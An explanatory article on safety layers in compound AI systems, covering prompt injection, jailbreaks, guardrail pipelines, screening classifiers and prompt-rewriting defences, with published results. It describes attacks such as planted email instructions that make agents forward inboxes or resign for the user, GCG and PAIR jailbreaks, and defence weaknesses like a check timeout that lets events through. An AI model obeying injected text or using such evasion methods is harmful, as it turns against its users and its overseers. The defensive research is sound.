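# Input rewriting, information extraction and tool checks as safety layers in compound AI systems

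## What is a compound AI system, and why put safety work outside the model?

A compound AI system is software that does an AI task using several interacting parts, such as calls to language models, retrievers (search components that fetch documents for a model to read) and ordinary programs. A simple example is a chatbot that searches the web before it answers. For safety, a developer can add a component that screens or rewrites a language model's input, or one that checks its output, without retraining the model. Engineers call such a component a guardrail stage or a safety layer. The model that does the user's task is the base model.

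*The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), an essay on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab's blog, introduced the term in February 2024. It defines a compound AI system as one that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components". It describes a model as only a statistical object, such as a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Zaharia and colleagues noticed that more and more leading results came from compound systems. Google's AlphaCode 2, which matched the 85th percentile of human entrants in programming contests, used language models to write up to a million candidate solutions, then filtered and scored them with the help of a module that runs code. ChatGPT Plus, their consumer example, combined a language model with a web browser, a Python interpreter and an image generator.

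*From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025), a survey of more than 220 papers, traces the term "compound AI system" to the Berkeley essay and represents such systems as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C is the set of other components, and D is the design that connects them. The notation is loose, but it helps show which part of a system a safety measure changes. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes a member of L. A safety layer leaves the base model unchanged and adds a component to C or changes D, so that the model receives less information or can do less.

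AlphaCode 2's engineers fixed the order of generating, filtering and scoring, whereas in ChatGPT Plus the language model's output determines when to call a tool and which one. Zaharia and colleagues treat it as an open design question whether the "control logic" should sit in traditional code or be driven by a model. *Building effective agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, calls a system a workflow if its models and tools follow code paths that a programmer laid down, and an agent if the model directs its own process.

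An assistant that pays a plumber's emailed invoice at the user's request can be built as a workflow or as an agent. In a workflow, a programmer writes down the steps: fetch the email, have a model extract the amount and account number, show both to the user, and call the bank. In an agent, the programmer supplies a set of tools (read the inbox, send mail, transfer money), and the model generates each call after reading the result of the last one. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for tasks where the number of steps can't be predicted. Paying a bill looks well defined, but a general assistant also has to book trips and answer letters. Nobody can script all of that, so it tends to end up as an agent. Much of the security trouble with agents starts because text they read during a task can influence which action comes next (the control flow).

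### The argument from control

Zaharia and colleagues give several reasons for building compound systems, including cost and fresher information, but the one that matters for safety is control. They argue that training influences a neural network but that it is nearly impossible to guarantee that a trained network will avoid a particular behaviour. Developers train and test a model on examples, while users and attackers can send it any text. A filter on the outputs applies to every output, however the model produced it. Similarly, a model trained on all of a company's files has in effect seen all of them, so a rule like "answer only from files that this user may open" has to be enforced by the part of the system that fetches the files.

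In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) sort defences by whether they sit in the model, with the user, or in the surrounding system. They don't expect better training or prompting to guarantee security, and they point to image recognition, where deliberately altered pictures remain an open problem after more than a decade of research. Asking the user to confirm each sensitive action works in theory, but tired people approve unsafe ones. They think careful system design may make it possible to build an agent that stays secure even though its language model is vulnerable.

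That hope applies only to some of the components outside the base model. Many guardrails are themselves language models or other trained classifiers, and the argument about training applies to them too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a detector makes attacks harder, because an attacker has to deceive two models, but cannot be guaranteed to stop every attack. Ordinary code that restricts what the system can do provides firmer guarantees. For example, if the payment assistant has no permission to send mail while it pays a bill, it cannot forward anything during that task, whatever instructions an email contains.

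The case for using models as guardrails is more modest and rests on division of labour. According to Anthropic, having one model instance screen queries while another answers them tends to work better than having a single call do both. This is a practitioner's observation, and Anthropic gives no figures for it.

Zaharia and colleagues also warn about their own proposal, writing that research has shown that a system such as a chatbot with a content filter "can create unforeseen security risks compared to individual models". They do not name the research in that sentence, but it is probably *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023), which had appeared five months earlier and fits the description closely.

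That team studied, among other things, filters that developers add to protect privacy and copyright by stopping a language model from repeating its training data word for word. A filter that blocks exactly the passages in the training set also reveals which passages are in it. The researchers used this to infer that the training data of GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, ended around October 2021. With a public language model, they recovered private cryptographic keys from the training set, including keys that the model had not memorised. They also found that filters which pool information across users to catch attackers can leak what other users have asked. All of these leaks occur because the filter's decisions depend on data that somebody wants to keep secret, so a filter that checks for abusive language against a public word list can leak much less.

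Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on compound systems, argue that each added model, library or device gives attackers another target, and that an attacker who chains weaknesses in several layers needs fewer special privileges than one who relies on a single weakness. In their example, a malicious prompt triggers a bug in a software library. The bug causes repeated access to one region of memory, which flips bits in the stored model and changes its answers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the safety of combinations as an open problem, because an injection detector, a document filter and a safety classifier may each perform well alone and still fail when an attacker works through them in a long interaction. These risks don't justify leaving out the safety layers, but they do mean that a developer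 has to test the assembled system, since good scores for the parts are weak evidence that the whole is safe.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and disclosure

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt that gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. For instance, someone who wants working malware might ask for it as a scene in a novel. The plumber's invoice doesn't involve a jailbreak, because the user only wants to pay a bill.

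In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker writes instructions into untrusted content, meaning text or images that neither the user nor the developer vouches for, such as web pages, emails and tool results. The model reads this content while working on the user's task and follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Some writers also call it "direct" prompt injection when users try to override a developer's instructions, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use one term for both. The narrower sense is more useful to a defender because it keeps attacks on the user separate from those the user carries out.

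The plumber's email contains an amount, an account number and a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger's address. An assistant that refused to read untrusted content would be safe from the instruction, but it could never pay the plumber, because the amount and the account number are in the same email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent gathers a month's invoices for the accounting department and one of the files contains an instruction to read other files and email them to the attacker.

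Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely, because a database has separate channels for commands and data, and a correctly written query keeps the two apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the same fix doesn't work for language models. A model receives the developer's instructions and the untrusted content as one run of text, with no separate channel for data, and predicts the next token from all of it. Developers can train the model to rank instructions above data, or mark the data with special delimiters, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate the two. David C therefore thinks it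 very possible that prompt injection will never be fully fixed, and he wants designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that behave the same way every time. He passes on a rule of thumb that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email would lose permission to send mail until it had finished.

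Two weeks later, OpenAI took a similar view in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in its web browser, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In one attack found by OpenAI's own testing, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI puts more of its effort into the model than David C recommends. It retrains the agent against each new class of attack it finds and also strengthens the surrounding safeguards.

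Prompt injection can expose private data, as the planted order to forward the inbox shows, but exposure can also happen with no attacker present. Banerjee and colleagues observe that queries to compound systems can contain medical records or financial documents, which users would want to keep from the model's owner and from other customers on the same platform. If the payment assistant calls a model on another company's servers, that company receives the plumber's account number and the rest of the email, even when the payment goes through as the user wished.

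### Measuring a safety layer

The obvious measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. For the invoice, a tester would plant many versions of the instruction and count how often the stranger receives the inbox's contents. An assistant that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also report benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the system completes when nobody is attacking it. Here that means how often the plumber gets paid when the email is clean.

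Many published figures on prompt injection come from one benchmark, AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built at ETH Zurich and the security firm Invariant Labs. (The first author also led the work on filters that leak.) It simulates four domains: office work with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; travel booking; and online banking. An agent gets 97 user tasks across the four. There are also 27 attacker goals, and within each domain the benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal:

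40 × 6 (office) + 21 × 5 (Slack) + 20 × 7 (travel) + 16 × 9 (banking) = 629 security test cases.

The attacker's text always arrives inside a tool result, such as the body of an email or a web page that the agent has to open. In one banking task, much like the plumber's invoice example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. One attacker goal in the same domain is to have as much money as possible sent to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues check the outcome with ordinary code that inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes, rather than with a language model, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

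The first results are from 2024 and from models that have since been replaced, but they show how to interpret the measures. More capable models were often easier to attack, probably because weak models failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's incompetence. Averages also hide wide variation between attacks. Against GPT-4o, then a leading model, attacks in the Slack domain succeeded 92% of the time. One travel attack never succeeded because it required two malicious actions and the agent often performed only one, which the scoring counts as a failure.

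The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a stage wrongly blocks or alters. Even a low rate at one stage can greatly reduce benign utility, which describes the whole system. One defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tried was a detector that checks each tool result and aborts the task if it finds anything suspicious. It lowered the attack success rate to 8%, but its false positives significantly reduced benign utility. The longest tasks in the benchmark take 18 tool calls. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless tool results, and its errors are independent, the probability that it won't wrongly abort such a task is 0.95 to the power of 18, or about 40%.

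The hardest measure to obtain is the attack success rate under adaptive attack, when the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Debenedetti and colleagues insist on it because a defence that stops any one fixed attack is easy to build. One defence they tested, repeating the user's request after every tool result, held up reasonably well against their standard attack, but they expected it to fail as soon as an attacker told the model to ignore *future* instructions. Adaptation can be as crude as picking the best of four stock phrasings for each test case, which raised the attackers' success against an undefended GPT-4o by another 10%. A more elaborate example is the attacker that found OpenAI's resignation email, a language model that the company had trained for the purpose. It could try a draft injection on a simulated agent, read the agent's reasoning, and revise the draft several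 times before committing to an attack.

AgentDojo has grown since 2024, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings of user task and attacker goal. In August 2026, *StepGuard* still used it to test a guard model placed just before each tool call. *StepGuard* also used AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and helpful third-party instructions. Such instructions are common in real email. For example, a plumber might write "please quote the invoice number with your payment", which is an instruction in untrusted content that the user would want the assistant to follow.

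## How is a guarded pipeline put together?

A developer can put guardrail stages where the user's message enters a compound system, where the system fetches documents, around each tool call, and where the answer goes out. Each stage can pass the material on unchanged, block it, alter it, or redirect it to another model or a person.

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, is a useful example because its documentation describes what a stage may do at each point in the pipeline. NVIDIA calls the stages rails and divides them into input, retrieval, dialog, execution and output rails. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), a paper about the toolkit, presents rails as a supplement to behaviour trained into the model. It recommends testing an application thoroughly, especially its safety rails, before putting it into production.

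### From the user's message to the answer

Suppose a company guards its payment assistant with NeMo, and a user writes, "Please pay the plumber's invoice that's in my inbox." The input rails process this message first. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, an input rail can reject the message, which ends further processing, or alter it, for instance by rephrasing it or masking sensitive data. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* includes a sample setup with three input rails: a language model that checks the message, a statistical test for jailbreaks, and a mask for personal data such as names and email addresses. Altering a message can also interfere with the user's request. If the user had given the plumber's name and the rail masked it, the assistant might not find the right email.

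Retrieval rails apply to passages that the system fetches from a knowledge base. They can keep a passage out of the model's prompt or mask parts of it.

Dialog rails let a developer script the handling of requests that are easy to foresee and leave the rest to the model. The toolkit first looks up examples similar to the user's message and has a language model generate a short standard label for the message, which NVIDIA calls its canonical form. If the developer has written a flow for that label, the flow determines the next step. Otherwise the model generates it. The toolkit then replies with a prepared text if one exists, and the model writes the reply if not. One reply can therefore take three model calls, although a setting merges them into one.

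Execution rails apply to the inputs and outputs of tools. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, a newer guide, adds that these rails control which actions can run. In the plumber's case, one execution rail could examine the email after the assistant opens the inbox, and another could check the payee and amount before the bank transfer. Finally, output rails can reject the assistant's answer or remove parts of it before the user reads it.

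Input and output rails are the most common types, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*. They suit a chatbot, where a jailbreak arrives in the user's message and the harm is in the text of the answer. They would do little against the planted instruction in the plumber's email, which arrives in a tool result and causes harm through a tool call. The stranger may already have the contents of the inbox before an output rail reads the assistant's final message.

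Each rail also takes time. Developers can run input rails or output rails in parallel to reduce the delay. NVIDIA advises against this when a rail alters the input, because the result can then depend on which rail finishes first. Developers can also save time by screening the answer in pieces as the model writes it. NVIDIA's sample setup uses pieces of 200 tokens and streams each one to the user before checking it, so the user may briefly see text that the rail then rejects.

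Redirecting a request to another model is useful when a stage flags a request that may well be harmless. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it put classifiers around the model to detect content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes flag normal content, and let users continue an interrupted conversation with the older Claude Sonnet 4, which it considered a lower risk in this area. A biology student flagged by mistake could then continue with a somewhat weaker model instead of getting a refusal. This approach requires an older model that can do less harm even when misused.

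### Scores and thresholds

Many stages rely on a screening classifier, a model that turns a text into a score. The developer sets a threshold, and the stage blocks or redirects any text that scores above it. One example is Llama Guard, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Meta fine-tuned it to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe under a written list of categories. Its score is the probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first word of its verdict. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless texts.

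The score can also come from a model that wasn't trained on safety. The jailbreak test in NVIDIA's sample setup uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Some automated attacks add strings of gibberish, which have very high perplexity, to the start or end of a prompt. The setup compares two perplexity-based numbers with fixed thresholds of 89.79 and 1845.65. Perplexity depends on the language and the kind of text, so a company whose customers write in slang or mix languages would probably need different thresholds.

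*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports false positive and false negative rates for each stage of a guarded research assistant. With GPT-5, the input stage wrongly flagged 8% of acceptable queries and missed 33% of the bad ones. Because most traffic is harmless, even an 8% false positive rate can produce many more false alarms than correct flags. If 10 out of 10,000 requests are attacks, a stage with these error rates catches about 7 of them and flags about 800 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

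At the output stage of the same system, the model o4-mini raised no false alarms but missed 61% of harmful reports. GPT-5 missed fewer, 45%, but raised false alarms on 6%. GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 on both, with 41% missed and 4% false alarms. A better classifier can reduce both errors at once, instead of exchanging one for the other as moving a threshold does.

### Constitutional Classifiers

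*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, describes Anthropic's attempt at better classifiers, which focus on a narrow range of very harmful requests, chiefly for help with weapons of mass destruction. The team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and what isn't, and had a language model generate example prompts and answers for each item. They then varied these examples, for instance by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results. One screens the user's input, and the other scores the answer as the base model writes it, so the system can stop partway through. When a new kind of threat appears, the team can change the list and generate new training data from it.

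Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak. This is a single prompting strategy that gets a model to answer most of a set of forbidden questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests for Anthropic to have sold it.

The team then built a more practical version and tested it mainly with automated attacks. The classifiers cut the success rate of a set of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. On real traffic, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to answer by 23.7%. When Anthropic opened a guarded model to public attack in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

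*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the compute demands of the first design and a weakness in it. A classifier that reads only the answer can miss harm that is apparent only in context, for example when a user and a model refer to dangerous chemicals by harmless code names. The new design therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Because this takes more compute, a lighter check first screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

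Suppose the first check uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the second uses 50. Running the second check on everything would take 50 units per exchange. If the first check runs on everything and sends only 4% of exchanges to the second, the average falls to 1 + 0.04 × 50 = 3 units. The first check can also use a low threshold, because the second can clear the harmless exchanges that the first one flags. But the second check never runs on an attack that the first one misses.

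Cunningham and colleagues reduce compute further with linear probes, very small classifiers that read the base model's internal activations. The base model already computes these activations, so a probe adds almost no compute. They report that the whole system uses a fortieth of the compute of an exchange classifier run on all traffic, and that it refuses 0.05% of production traffic. They also claim strong protection against universal jailbreaks, based on more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

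These are probably the best-documented results for any screening classifier, but they come from the company that sells the guarded model. They also cover only a few subjects, which are unusually easy to separate from ordinary conversation because almost nobody needs, for example, detailed instructions for making nerve gas. The method might do less well for fraud or hacking, where a legitimate request can read almost exactly like a malicious one. Linear probes also require access to the base model's internals, so a company that uses another company's model over the internet usually can't add them.

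### Two applications

DeepResearchGuard, a system by Huang and colleagues, guards a "deep research" assistant, which takes a question, plans a search, reads web pages and writes a report. One guard agent, itself a language model, checks the query, the plan, the sources and the report. It assigns the query, the plan and the report each a category and a severity from 1 to 3. Severity 3 normally stops the process. At severity 1 or 2, the agent revises the text and passes on the revised version. The next section discusses whether such rewriting stops determined attackers.

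The user reviews the guard agent's verdict when the agent's confidence in it falls below a threshold. The user can accept the verdict, rewrite the text, mark it as safe or unsafe, or look at similar past cases. The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.8 when there are signs of risk, such as severity ratings that have increased from one stage to the next. User review could work well when the guard has misread an honest user's question, but it is an odd safeguard against a jailbreak because the user who can overrule the guard may be the attacker.

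At the source stage, the guard instead rates each web page for helpfulness, authority and timeliness. It gives a malicious page the lowest score and a warning tag, but still passes the page to the model that writes the report. Detection was also poor at this stage, where the best model caught about a third of the harmful sources.

Huang and colleagues tested the system on 828 queries with five models from 2024 and 2025. The guards raised the share of harmful queries that the assistant handled safely by an average of 16.5 percentage points, to between 54% and 61%, which left 39% to 46% handled unsafely. With o4-mini, the input guard alone accounted for more than half of the gain, raising the rate from 32% to 45%. Surprisingly for an added filter, it also lowered the share of harmless queries that the system refused, from 14% to 6%, most likely because its revisions removed wording that would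 have made the base model refuse.

Ryt AI, a Malaysian bank's assistant, is much closer to the plumber's invoice example. Customers type a request such as "Transfer RM10 to Mike" or send a photo of a bill, and the assistant prepares the payment. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system runs guardrails, intent classification, action and confirmation in a fixed order, which makes it a workflow in the previous section's terms.

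The guardrails agent returns a short structured record containing a safe or unsafe verdict, the category of any violation, and a message for the customer. Unlike DeepResearchGuard's input stage, it cannot revise a suspicious request. A request that passes goes to the intent classifier, which assigns one of six labels, such as payment, account inquiry or general question. For a payment, the next agent extracts five fields: the recipient's name, the bank, the account number or other identifier, the amount and the reference. Ordinary software then checks that the fields make sense, checks the balance, applies transfer limits and screens for money laundering. Finally, the customer sees a summary and must approve, decline or edit it. Malaysian rules also require a second authentication step, such as a fingerprint or password, for larger payments.

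The intent classifier and the list of fields probably do as much for safety as the guardrails agent, although Chua and colleagues present the guardrails as the first line of defence. If a malicious message gets past the guardrails, the worst it can do through the payment agent is fill in a transfer form, and the customer still has to approve the transfer. DeepResearchGuard has no comparable limit, since a research assistant has to handle free text at every stage. A bank can impose such a limit because it offers only a few services.

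Ryt AI is probably weakest against false values in a valid format. Its image screening checks for content such as nudity and graphic violence. A forged plumber's invoice with the attacker's account number contains no such content, and all five fields would pass the format checks. The customer would have to notice the wrong account number in the summary, and might miss it because few people remember their plumber's account number.

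Chua and colleagues report that the system serves more than 50,000 users and handles about 80,000 transactions a month. They found hallucinations (invented or wrong statements) in fewer than 1.5% of cases, mostly in answers to general questions. They also tested jailbreak attempts, but they report the results only as part of a "risk tolerance" rating by compliance experts and give no attack success rate. The paper is good evidence that a bank can run such a pipeline every day, but weak evidence about how well it withstands attacks.

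### Keeping the number of checks down

A research assistant or a banking app has a fixed number of stages, but an agent can make dozens of tool calls, and running every check on every event would be slow and expensive. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), an Oracle framework for systems of one or more agents, uses eligibility rules to avoid this. Each check has a rule specifying which kinds of event it applies to, and ordinary code skips the check for all others.

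Their implementation has three such checks within each agent, all run by one mid-sized language model separate from the agent's own. The first looks for malicious instructions in the user's messages, and the second looks for planted instructions in tool results. The third determines whether a proposed tool call serves what the user wants, and it runs only if at least one proposed call could change something. Calls that the developer has explicitly marked as read-only are exempt. If the marking is missing or malformed, the check runs.

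The plumber's invoice example has six events: the user's request, the call to read the inbox, the email that comes back, the call to transfer money, the bank's receipt, and the final answer. Running all three checks on every event would take 18 model calls. The eligibility rules reduce this to 4, because reading the inbox is exempt and no check applies to the final answer.

Checks that are eligible for the same event run in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of calls. Kachuee and colleagues tested a version with three checks, each for a different kind of event, so running them in parallel saves no time until a developer adds more checks. They don't report delays or the number of calls saved.

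When checks disagree, the pipeline applies the strictest verdict. From strictest to most lenient, the verdicts are to block the action, ask the user to confirm it, send the agent feedback so that it can correct itself, or allow the action. This rule requires no further model call, but a single mistaken check is enough to interrupt a task. To limit such interruptions, Kachuee and colleagues tuned the checks to a false positive rate of at most 1% on their development data.

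In systems with several agents, MAS-Guard adds a second layer that controls which agents may communicate and what they may send each other. With both layers, the overall attack success rate on six benchmarks fell from 27.1% to 4.8% for agents built on GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 30.9% to 8.8% for those built on Grok 4.3. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 1.6 and 0.6 percentage points, respectively. The three checks inside the agents provided most of the protection. On their own, they lowered the attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Terra to 7.8%. The attacks came from existing benchmarks, one of which the team had to rebuild, so the results cover only fixed attacks, not ones adapted to the defense.

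Two design choices would matter for the payment assistant. First, the check on tool calls tests whether the *kind* of action fits the user's request, and its designers state that it does not assess whether the arguments are correct or the destination is authorised. It might well stop an assistant from forwarding the inbox, which nobody asked for, but a transfer to the wrong account would look like the payment the user requested. Second, the layer between agents has a time limit, which was 45 seconds per event in the experiments. If the time runs out, MAS-Guard cancels the unfinished checks, records the timeout and lets the event through. This keeps a slow check from freezing the application, but an attacker who could slow the checks down could get a message through unexamined.

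## Does rewriting a user's prompt stop jailbreaks?

Input rewriting, which replaces a user's prompt with another version before the base model processes it, works well against jailbreaks that depend on exact wording. It is much less effective against a harmful request in fluent language, because a good rewrite preserves the request's meaning.

Researchers began studying prompt rewriting as a defense in 2023, mostly in response to an attack called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). GCG is a search program that adds a string of about 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request and keeps replacing tokens until the model complies. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish, and it is fitted so closely to the model that small changes tend to stop it from working. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that altering 10% of the characters in such suffixes could cut their success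 rate on Vicuna, an open model, from 98% to below 1%.

### Paraphrasing and retokenization

A paraphrase changes the words of a prompt but keeps its meaning, so a gibberish suffix added to jailbreak a model is unlikely to remain intact. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before passing it to one of three small open models. On Guanaco-7B, paraphrasing cut the attack success rate from 96% to 33%. Guanaco answered 31% of the same harmful requests even with no suffix attached, so paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's effect.

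The other two models fit this explanation. Paraphrasing cut the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B from 0.79 to 0.05, the same as its rate without an attack. On Alpaca-7B the rate fell only from 0.96 to 0.88, because the model answered 95% of the harmful requests even without an attack. That small improvement came from the paraphraser, which sometimes refused to reword a harmful prompt. These models are long out of date, but I expect that in newer ones, too, paraphrasing can restore only refusals that the model had already learned.

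Paraphrasing prompts lowered performance on AlpacaEval, a test of everyday instructions, by about 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco. Part of the loss may come from GPT-3.5 occasionally answering a prompt instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest paraphrasing only prompts that a detector has flagged, so that a false alarm gives the user a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal.

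Retokenization is a milder change that keeps every character of the prompt and alters only how the software splits the text into tokens, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". Jain and colleagues randomly skipped 40% of the steps that normally merge short tokens into longer ones. The attack success rate fell to 0.52 on both Vicuna and Guanaco, but rose from 0.70 to 0.78 on Falcon-7B. Vicuna also became more willing to answer harmful requests that had no suffix (0.11, up from 0.06). The team suggests that models learn to refuse harmful requests in their usual tokenization and refuse less reliably when the tokens are unfamiliar.

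### SmoothLLM and its vote

SmoothLLM, a defence by Robey and colleagues, relies on the fragility of adversarial suffixes. It makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each. The base model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as jailbroken or not. The judge can be another model or a search for phrases like "I'm sorry". SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers that has the majority label. Most of the prompt's characters stay the same, but someone who asks an ordinary question gets an answer to a misspelled version of it.

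Suppose that each altered copy defeats the attack with probability 0.7, independently of the others. With five copies, the defence succeeds if at least three of them do:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

With eleven copies, the figure rises to about 0.92. But voting amplifies whichever outcome is already more likely, so if each copy has less than a 0.5 chance of defeating the attack, every additional pair of copies lowers the majority's chance of defeating it. If each copy defeats the attack with probability 0.4, a majority of five does so with probability 0.32, and a majority of eleven with probability 0.25.

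The 0.7 also has to hold for each individual prompt. If seven out of ten attacks always fail once their characters change and the other three always still work, the average is 0.7, but voting doesn't help because all the copies of any one prompt give the same result.

Robey and colleagues derive the probability for a single copy by assuming *k*-instability, which means that a suffix stops working exactly when at least *k* of its characters have changed. The attack prompts in their Llama 2 experiments averaged 168 characters, including 95 in the suffix. Changing 10% of a prompt alters 16 characters, on average about 9 of them in the suffix, so an attack that breaks after 5 changes will fail almost every time. Real attacks probably don't have such a sharp breaking point, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic guarantee for SmoothLLM instead.

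In tests, SmoothLLM with more than six copies brought GCG's success rate below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. A version of GCG adapted to the defence did no better. But SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewording a harmful request until another complies, and the resulting prompts are readable text.

SmoothLLM runs the base model once for every copy of the prompt. It also lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%, with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM works better with Llama Guard as the judge than with a search for stock phrases, but Llama Guard adds a second model to a defence that already takes about ten passes.

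### Semantic smoothing

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) keeps the vote but replaces the random typos with seven kinds of rewrite that aim to preserve meaning: correcting spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting. A small trained selector chooses among them for each prompt. It tends to pick light changes, such as spelling correction, for ordinary prompts and heavier ones, such as summaries, for attacks.

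Semantic smoothing interfered with ordinary use much less than SmoothLLM did. In a test of following precise instructions, Vicuna met 46.8% of the requirements with no defence, 44.2% with semantic smoothing, and between 18.7% and 29.2% with different versions of SmoothLLM. Semantic smoothing lowered Llama 2's score more, from 44.7% to 31.1%.

Ji and colleagues first replayed attacks that had all succeeded against undefended Vicuna. Semantic smoothing cut GCG's success rate to 2% and PAIR's to 20%. When PAIR could test its prompts on the defended system and revise them, it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 76% against Vicuna alone. Under the same conditions, AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks from handwritten ones, succeeded 42% of the time.

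One of their examples shows why a summary can help but may not be enough. The attack asks for the steps of mail fraud as part of a story set in a world where crime is legal. The summary leaves out that crime is legal there, a detail that might have persuaded the model to comply, but keeps the story and the request for the steps.

### What a faithful rewrite keeps

The main objection to rewriting as a defence against jailbreaks is that a rewriter that preserves a prompt's meaning also preserves any harmful meaning. If someone asks for working malware as a scene in a novel, a faithful paraphrase is still a request for working malware in a novel. To remove the harm, the rewriter has to identify which part of the prompt is harmful, so it will make the same kinds of mistakes as a classifier.

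A rewriter's mistakes may also be harder to notice than a filter's. If a rewriter quietly turns a novelist's question into a safer one, the novelist gets a fluent answer to a different question, whereas a novelist who is wrongly blocked by a filter can see the problem and rephrase. DeepResearchGuard carries this risk because its guard agent revises queries of low or medium severity.

A suffix that looks like gibberish can carry meaning that survives a rewrite. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 successful GCG prompts, and in 83 of them the suffix became a readable instruction, for example to write the answer as a poem or as computer code. When volunteers saw a model's answer beside two such paraphrases, they picked the matching one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So a paraphraser that can interpret a suffix may translate the attack into plain English instead of deleting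 it. The translation may well be less effective, since the original depended on its exact tokens, but this needs testing on each model.

Attackers do even better when they plan for the defence. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested defences where the only forbidden output was the word "purple". Their attacks reduced paraphrasing's success rate as a defence from nearly 100% to between 10% and 38% on three models.

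### Backtranslation

The useful kind of rewrite would strip away the disguise and leave the harmful request in plain view, where a model with good safety training can refuse it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, try to get one from the model's answer instead of the user's prompt:

1. The base model answers the original prompt, but the system holds the answer back.
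2. A second model reads only the answer and guesses what request could have led to it. If several requests are possible, it gives the most harmful one.
3. The base model receives the guessed request as a new prompt.
4. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too. Otherwise the user gets the original answer, unchanged.

In one test, PAIR disguised a request for a plan to steal from a charity as a job for a "criminal mastermind". Paraphrasing kept both the role and the heist, and GPT-3.5 supplied a plan. From that plan, the second model guessed the request "Steal from a high-value target", which GPT-3.5 refused. The guess left out the charity, but this didn't matter because the system uses the guess only to decide whether to refuse. The method is similar to intent extraction, which the next section covers.

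Wang and colleagues compared the three defences on Vicuna-13B. They used 50 harmful requests for the attacks and 80 ordinary prompts to measure quality and speed. The PAIR column shows results for an attacker that could try its prompts on the defended system.

| Defence | GCG success rate | PAIR success rate | Answer quality (1–10) | Seconds per ordinary prompt |
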